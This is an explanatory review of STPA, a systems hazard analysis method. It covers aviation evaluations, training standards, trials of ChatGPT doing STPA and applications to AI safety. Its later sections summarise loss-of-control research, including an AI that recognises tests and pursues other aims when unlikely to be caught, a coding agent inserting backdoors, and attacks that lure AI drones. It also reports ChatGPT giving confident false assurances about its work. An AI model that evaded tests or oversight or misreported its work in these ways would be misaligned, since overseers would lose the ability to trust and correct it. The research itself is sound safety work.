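The percentages fit a group of 16 respondents, in which case eleven answered yes to the 737 MAX question, one answered no and four didn't answer. Thomas and Van Houdt explain that the discussion of the accidents ran over time and some participants missed part of it, which may account for the blanks. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The participants were judging a counterfactual after learning what had gone wrong. Because the crashes began with a failed sensor, a failure-based analysis had a starting point, but the standard process handled pilots' reactions badly. The participants' view that STPA deals better with assumptions about people is relevant to that weakness.

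Thomas helped develop the method he was evaluating, and his co-author, Van Houdt, was one of the project's FAA sponsors. They acknowledge that participation depended on who had time, that participants spoke for themselves and not for their agencies, and that the project did not apply STPA to a full certification programme or train anyone to lead an analysis. The FAA still lacks guidance for companies that want to submit an STPA-based safety case, and it lacks detailed criteria for reviewing one.

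The participants also thought that a manufacturer that finds a new hazard by trying a new method has little reason to tell the regulator, because disclosure could delay certification and bring scrutiny that competitors avoid. If they are right, manufacturers will be slow to adopt a new method voluntarily, however good it is.

### Comparisons by other researchers

An appendix to the FAA report lists 60 evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation. Almost all are favourable, and none records a hazard that an older method found and STPA missed. Most come from talks at MIT's annual workshop on STAMP and STPA, where people whose trials went badly are less likely to speak. One of the more rigorous entries is a 2017 study from MIT and the US Air Force. Separate expert teams analysed an unmanned aircraft with STPA and with functional hazard analysis, which asks what happens when each function of the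 aircraft fails. Functional hazard analysis did not cover five of nine types of unsafe coordination between controllers at all. However, the study was part of a project to extend STPA to coordination, so measuring the methods against those nine types probably favoured STPA.

Kim summarizes a Japanese space agency trial on an unmanned spacecraft, in which STPA found everything a fault tree had found and more. Thomas and Leveson co-wrote the study.

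Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner of the University of Stuttgart ran a controlled experiment, published in 2015, in which students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to small safety-critical systems. STPA covered more kinds of software safety requirements but took beginners longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner worked independently of Thomas, but their group developed software to support STPA.

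In 2019, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues at Lund University reported a result less favourable to STPA. They analysed a car's forward collision avoidance system with FMEA, and the findings were similar to those of their own earlier STPA of the same system. The comparison covers one system and one research group, and knowledge from the STPA could have carried over into the FMEA. Still, it counts against any strong claim that FMEA cannot identify hazards involving software or interactions.

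The *STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method, notes that few of the older methods have been scientifically evaluated either. The evidence so far suggests that STPA often finds hazards a team has not already identified, especially those involving software and people. The case for replacing the older methods is much weaker, since few studies have looked for hazards that STPA misses.

### The missing probabilities

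Regulators also want to know how likely a hazard is. The NRC defines risk by what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are, and aircraft rules require catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable. STPA helps identify what can go wrong and the consequences, but it doesn't quantify likelihood. A team with hundreds of scenarios and a limited budget therefore needs another way to rank them.

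Thomas replies that software has no meaningful failure rate. The records of a thousand similar pumps give a fair idea of how often a pump wears out, but software does not wear out. Given the same inputs and internal state, the lander's computer would have shut down the engines every time. The error was in the requirements, and there is no set of similar requirements from which to estimate a rate. Some FAA participants thought the same was true of people, and one called it misleading to assign a number to human performance.

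The reply is a good argument against invented numbers, but it doesn't show that likelihood is irrelevant. Even if software always responds to a situation in the same way, the situation may be common or rare. Pilots move thrust levers unusually fast on some proportion of flights, for example, and an airline could measure that. It is harder to know in advance which situations matter, and STPA can help with that. Shin, Lee and Shin note in *A novel approach for quantitative importance analysis of DI&C systems in NPP* that quantified failure data for digital equipment in nuclear plants are very difficult to obtain, even for researchers who want to use them.

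Thomas himself takes a softer position with the NRC, writing that STPA findings can "inform" estimates of likelihood. HAZCADS applies this idea by using STPA to decide what belongs in the fault tree. Combining the methods this way seems more useful than choosing between them, provided nobody deletes a scenario because of a guessed probability.

### Skill, standards and failed projects

Results also depend on who does the analysis. Thomas distinguishes his short workshop tutorials from proper training, which takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction. To earn a certificate, participants must apply STPA to a real system and meet 25 criteria. The NRC study refers to an 80-hour class. Even that does not qualify someone to be a facilitator, the experienced practitioner who guides a team and checks its work. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, becoming qualified generally takes years of leading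 large, successful projects, and teams without a qualified facilitator have limited success.

Far fewer people probably have that experience than are trying the method. By 2024 the *STPA Handbook* had been downloaded 220,000 times, and MIT's workshops had drawn 2,769 participants from aviation alone. Thomas and Van Houdt warn that reading papers and attending workshops gives people familiarity with the method at best.

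SAE published J3307 in March 2025 to define what counts as a proper STPA analysis. Vernacchia, who chairs the task force responsible and worked on the General Motors parking study, says in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) that practitioners from more than 47 companies spent five years on it. For each part of STPA, the standard sets out objectives, activities and documents that the team must produce. It also covers facilitators and a written implementation plan, and has an appendix on risk estimation. A customer can write J3307 into a contract because it states what is required, whereas SAE's older J3187 explains how to do the analysis.

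*Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes how William Young, who created a security version of STPA, used the new standard to audit a government-funded project. Over several years, talented engineers had applied STPA to a high-consequence information system without producing what the sponsor wanted. The audit covered 70 items, two of which did not apply, and scored the rest from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). Fifty-seven scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2 and none scored 3. The team had used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required activities. It had no experienced facilitator, no formal training and no implementation plan.

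Thomas and Young note that the standard came out only in March 2025, so the project had not followed it from the start. They also say that without the audit, people might have concluded that "STPA doesn't work".

Given these scores, that conclusion would have been unfair, because the team had hardly carried out STPA. But if good results are credited to the method and bad ones are blamed on the team, no result can count against the method. Other methods have this problem too. At the 2013 NRC meeting, committee member John Stetkar warned that fault trees also depend on what individual analysts choose to leave out. The EPRI team also needed a trained facilitator to walk them through HAZOP at least twice.

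Thomas and Young contrast the failed project with the XQ-58A study, which had training and a facilitator. But they give no J3307 score for that study or any other successful one. If successful projects also scored mostly zeros, the missing activities could not explain why this one failed. In a fair test, an auditor would score several completed analyses against J3307 before anyone knew the outcomes. A separate group could then compare the analyses' findings with sealed records of what went wrong in service. If the high-scoring analyses missed as much as the low-scoring ones, the method would be at fault. Even if they did better, buyers would have to count the cost of training and facilitators, since a team of capable engineers evidently could not manage without them.

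## Language models and the case for systems engineering in AI safety

Experienced facilitators are scarce, so handing an STPA team's work to a language model is tempting. People had been urging Thomas to try this with ChatGPT, and he had heard of teams already doing so on safety-critical systems. He could find no careful study of the results, so he ran his own trial in June 2024. Thomas (2024) reports the trial in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, then applies STPA to the person who has to check the model's output.

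### Two hazards in two hours

Thomas uploaded the *STPA Handbook* and asked ChatGPT for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. Identifying these is only the first step of an STPA analysis, and the handbook supplies the definitions and a sentence pattern for writing hazards. One of the first hazards ChatGPT listed was a malfunction of the thermal control system, which is a component failure, whereas an STPA hazard is a state of the whole satellite. Thomas pointed out that the system was the satellite and asked again. The next list came with an assurance that its hazards followed the STPA guideline, but it included another component failure, an onboard processing unit that fails to execute commands.

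Human analysts had already identified three hazards for satellites: exposing people or sensitive equipment to harmful emissions, entering an unstable or unrecoverable orbit, and being unable to collect or return mission data. ChatGPT took two hours, 22 prompts and 6,400 words to produce its final list of two hazards.

ChatGPT responded to each correction with the smallest change of wording that would satisfy it. When Thomas asked it to start over, it kept amending its first answer. It did not follow some of the handbook's rules until he repeated them, and later broke them again. Thomas had to point out every mistake separately, sometimes word by word, whereas a student who has misunderstood one rule will often reread the chapter and fix related mistakes too. Some phrases seemed to come from published examples, including outdated ones that break the handbook's rules.

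Thomas concludes that ChatGPT took about ten times as long as a person. He compares it with the typical time for this task, 10 to 20 minutes, rather than with people who did the task alongside it. The figure also leaves out the 20 to 30 minutes that a beginner first spends learning the material. With that time included, ChatGPT took two to four times as long as a beginner's first attempt. Either way, the facilitator saved no time, spending two hours on detailed correction instead of 10 to 20 minutes on review.

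The trial covered one system. Thomas used simple prompts because others had proposed them, and did not try any designed for STPA. He expected ChatGPT to improve but did not know when it would be good enough. The model he used is now several generations old, so his result is weak evidence about current models.

### Later tests

In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA on their own and found similar problems. Both models failed to use systems thinking or to follow up on their earlier answers.

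Models do better when people complete the first two steps for them. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a set of losses and hazards, some examples, and a picture of the control structure for the handbook's aircraft brakes. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA judged 78% of the unsafe control actions and 98% of the scenarios to be correct and useful. In two earlier tests that the paper summarizes, about half of the outputs or fewer were correct.

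The 98% figure is questionable because the prompt included hazards that the handbook gives for other systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. One scenario in the analysis of aircraft brakes was "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection". The annotators marked all 22 correct and useful, although the study's definition of "incorrect" includes scenarios unrelated to the system. Without them, 27 useful scenarios remain. The prompt partly explains the irrelevant scenarios, and the unsafe control actions did all concern the brakes. But one of those actions, braking during the takeoff roll, is almost identical to an example in the handbook, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have seen the handbook in training. GPT-4o did improve on the handbook in one place by linking a non-patient's exposure to radiation with the loss "physical injury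 to a patient or nonpatient", a connection that Leveson and Thomas had left out.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer tool that makes it harder for a model to skip anything, using models from five vendors. The software creates a slot for every controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill it or explain why it does not apply. The tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, but none of the paper's four main findings compares these with an expert's analysis. The tool also leaves the losses, hazards and control structure to the model's free text, and ChatGPT went wrong on hazards in 2024. So neither study repeats Thomas's test, which would take little effort with a current model.

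### The reviewer as a controller

In the second half of his talk, Thomas treats the human facilitator as a controller and ChatGPT as the process under control. The facilitator's commands are instructions, corrections and acceptance. The feedback consists of the proposed results, ChatGPT's review of its own work, and its assurances. Among the unsafe control actions are failing to correct a wrong result and accepting one. Thomas looks for explanations in three parts of the loop:

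| Part of the loop | How the reviewer could come to accept a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Decision-making | A flood of results arrives quickly, and the reviewer falls back on scanning for mistakes that people typically make |
| Process model | The reviewer believes that no mistakes remain, or takes an accurate list of common mistakes as proof that ChatGPT understands them |
| Feedback | ChatGPT corrects the exact wording the reviewer flagged, leaves related errors in place, and confidently claims to have avoided the handbook's traps |

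Analysts using the extension for human controllers that France and Thomas developed for drivers also look for reasons a wrong action could have seemed right. Facilitators have spent years learning which mistakes students make, and they can usually assume that a student who can explain a rule understands it. Neither that experience nor that assumption is reliable with a language model. Thomas warns that most of ChatGPT's wrong results would look reasonable to someone without STPA training, and those people are the most likely to want the help. People familiar with the method can also miss errors, as the annotators did when they approved a satellite scenario for an aircraft brake.

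After each group of problems in the slides, Thomas asks how a team would mitigate them but offers no answer. One remedy that follows from his analysis is for reviewers to list hazards themselves before they see the model's list, and to disregard the model's evaluation of its own output. This would use up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

Tetteh and colleagues apply STPA to their own tool and rely more on software. They analyze the language model, the automated checks and the engineer on call, and identify dangers such as unlogged model calls and reports sent with unresolved errors. From these they derive 29 principles for the tool, which now blocks the PDF and email versions of a report until it passes eight checks or an engineer records a reason for overriding them. On a small set of 20 adversarial cases, the principles that govern the model's writing raised its mean safety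 score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a generic instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

The eight checks look for problems such as vague wording, overconfidence and missing links, so a clearly written but wrong hazard could pass them all. A clean report might then add to the reviewer's confidence that no mistakes remain.

### Flawed requirements

The ChatGPT trial was about using AI to do safety engineering. A year earlier, Leveson and Thomas had written about what safety engineering should do for systems full of software, and they brought up AI at the end of their argument.

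Leveson and Thomas begin with the age of safety certification methods, most of which are 40 to 60 years old. Engineers then built systems mainly out of hardware, so reliable parts seemed to make a safe system. Leveson and Thomas believe that in many software-related accidents, if not most, the software met its requirements but the requirements were flawed, as in the Mars Polar Lander accident.

If so, the usual remedies miss the main problem. Testing finished software shows whether it meets its requirements, and a formal proof shows this more conclusively. Strict development standards make it more likely that programmers implement the requirements faithfully. None of these is designed to reveal that a requirement is wrong or missing, and a backup computer built to the same requirements will have the same flaw. Leveson and Thomas cite Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, who conceded in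 1996 that problems had nearly always come from poor analysis of requirements or poor management.

Finding such a flaw late does not help much, because a proper fix would then require expensive redesign and everyone has an incentive to argue that a small patch is safe enough. Leveson and Thomas conclude that engineers must work out at the start how the whole system has to behave, then divide those requirements among its components.

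This is a good argument against treating a proof or a test score as sufficient, but it is less convincing against late testing in general, because a realistic test can expose a missing requirement. Leveson and Thomas also give no count to support "most".

They ask how to assure that AI components meet their safety requirements, and they leave this as a research question. Engineers are fairly good at making ordinary software meet a written requirement, but with a learned model this may be harder than writing the requirement. A hospital can write an excellent requirement, such as "never invent a dose", and still have no way to guarantee that the model will meet it. Good system design can limit how much depends on the model meeting its requirements, but whatever still does needs some other form of assurance.

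### Google's outages

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have adopted STPA for software, which has no physical parts to break. In an article published by USENIX, a computing association, they illustrate the method with a 2021 outage. A program automatically reduced a service's computing quota when the service seemed to be using less than its share. For one critical service, the program received a usage figure that was far too low and calculated a new quota below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a warning. The program worked as designed, but the bad feedback caused the outage. Engineers had paid much more attention to the program's algorithm than to the data it relied on.

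Thomas now teaches the method alongside Google staff. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, presented at MIT's March 2026 workshop, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) had participants analyse how an engineer could fail to withdraw a faulty software release. In one scenario, the engineer sees the errors but does not blame the release because no customers have complained. In another, the engineer orders the withdrawal, but the system refuses because an earlier emergency fix has left it in a state it does not recognize. Thomas and colleagues also report that STPA revealed seven critical flaws, in 26 engineer-hours, in a design that Google had approved and was ready to ship. They do not say what a second ordinary review of the same length would have found.

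Skill in STPA has spread slowly at Google. Holthaus writes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that the company began training people in 2021. Examples such as the Mars Polar Lander left software engineers wondering what STPA had to do with them, so the instructors switched to cases from Google. The first three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of those registered came. Most attendees did not go on to try STPA on their own systems.

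Google's engineers mention AI as one reason their systems are becoming harder to understand, but their worked examples are about quotas and software releases. The session they taught with Thomas did not cover AI safety.

### STPA applied to AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to a linear regression that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The steps needed few changes, though the researchers added privacy, creativity and diversity to the list of losses. They repeatedly found missing feedback between the people who build a dataset and the people who later train a model on it, a problem that inspecting the dataset or the model alone would probably not reveal. However, the most common type of unsafe control action they found was a malfunctioning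 controller, such as a pump that cannot release enough insulin, which an older failure-based method would also look for.

None of those systems was an autonomous agent. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) examine AI that might escape human control. They take the simplest case, in which people supervise a system that contains an AI, and list ways each part of the control loop could fail. For example, the operators may overestimate or underestimate what the AI can do, or depend on it so heavily that they will not switch it off. Barrett and colleagues tried the list on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agents scan chats for bomb threats, and found many entries relevant. They also cite Simon Mylius's study of a coding agent that might insert backdoors, in which STPA identified causes that a less structured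 analysis could miss.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, also studied a coding agent, this time inside a generic AI company based on public documents. They used STPA with two related methods. Using one of these, STECA, which examines early plans for missing controllers and feedback, the researchers found that the documents name somebody who can expand an AI's deployment before an audit but nobody who can restrict it. The documents also name no one responsible for assessing catastrophic risk, although the law requires companies to assess it. Companies may have such people without saying so, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same sources. Still, a regulator could ask a company specific questions about these gaps, which tests of the model alone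 would not have revealed.

*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, describes a wargame in which one team defended a swarm of AI-run surveillance drones and another attacked it. The defenders used STPA-Sec, the security version of STPA, to anticipate attacks, and the attackers used a modified form of it to plan them. The drones were designed to investigate anything ambiguous, so in one successful attack, the attackers created ambiguous signs to lure a drone away from the real threat. This did not require the vision model to make an error.

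The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21 attacks, and ten succeeded at least in part. They had also overlooked the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable. Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks, but no team of defenders used another method for comparison, so there is no way to tell whether ten out of 21 is a good score. The exercise shows that a completed STPA can leave large gaps, which the mostly favourable studies in aviation rarely report.

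### Where the transfer is difficult

Jeffrey Snover, a retired Microsoft and Google engineer and a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote *AI Safety Is a Category Error* in March 2026 after attending the MIT workshop. He makes the much broader argument that only systems can be safe or unsafe, and an AI model is just one component of a system. An app that can only answer "hot dog" or "not hot dog" is safe however capable the model inside it. The same model would be dangerous if it recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor.

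The hot dog app is safe because an engineer limited it to two outputs. Bowers and Thomas could likewise treat the drone's neural networks as a black box because only a few commands reached the aircraft. A coding agent that can change a company's software and infrastructure is far less constrained, so the system's safety depends heavily on how the model tends to behave. Snover accepts part of this argument, writing that engineers need measured failure rates for AI components and ways to detect failures as they happen, and that they don't yet have either as they do for hard disks.

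That freedom also complicates the third step of STPA, in which the analyst goes through a list of commands, because "submit code" could refer to any program, whereas "open the doors" means one thing on a train. Carlucci and colleagues keep the analysis manageable by staying at a high level of abstraction, as Thomas did with his train. This works well for studying reviewers, approval rules and delays, but the analyst learns much less about which code would be dangerous.

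Another difficulty is that nobody can read a neural network's control algorithm. Barrett and colleagues reply that people are also "somewhat inscrutable black boxes" who can deceive, and STPA has always included people. This is reasonable, but analysts know a great deal about how people think, and can make a good guess at why a driver did not brake. Thomas could not work out why ChatGPT kept misunderstanding him, which made it hard to correct. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that AI may differ in kind from people in its speed and the scale on which it can deceive.

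A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the operators believe that testing has shown the AI to be safe, but it recognized the tests and pursues other aims once it is unlikely to be caught. STPA can describe this as a false process model sustained by misleading feedback. The usual remedy is better feedback, such as another sensor, but a model, unlike an aircraft's wheels, might change its behaviour because it is being measured. Barrett and colleagues say that their framework is not meant to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the aims its designers intended. Carlucci and colleagues recommend combining system-level analysis with tests of the model.

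Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether any of this would work for an AI far more capable than people. Such a system might be impossible to control, in which case no control structure would be adequate. They suggest that the analysis could still be useful if it showed the designers this in time to stop them from building it.
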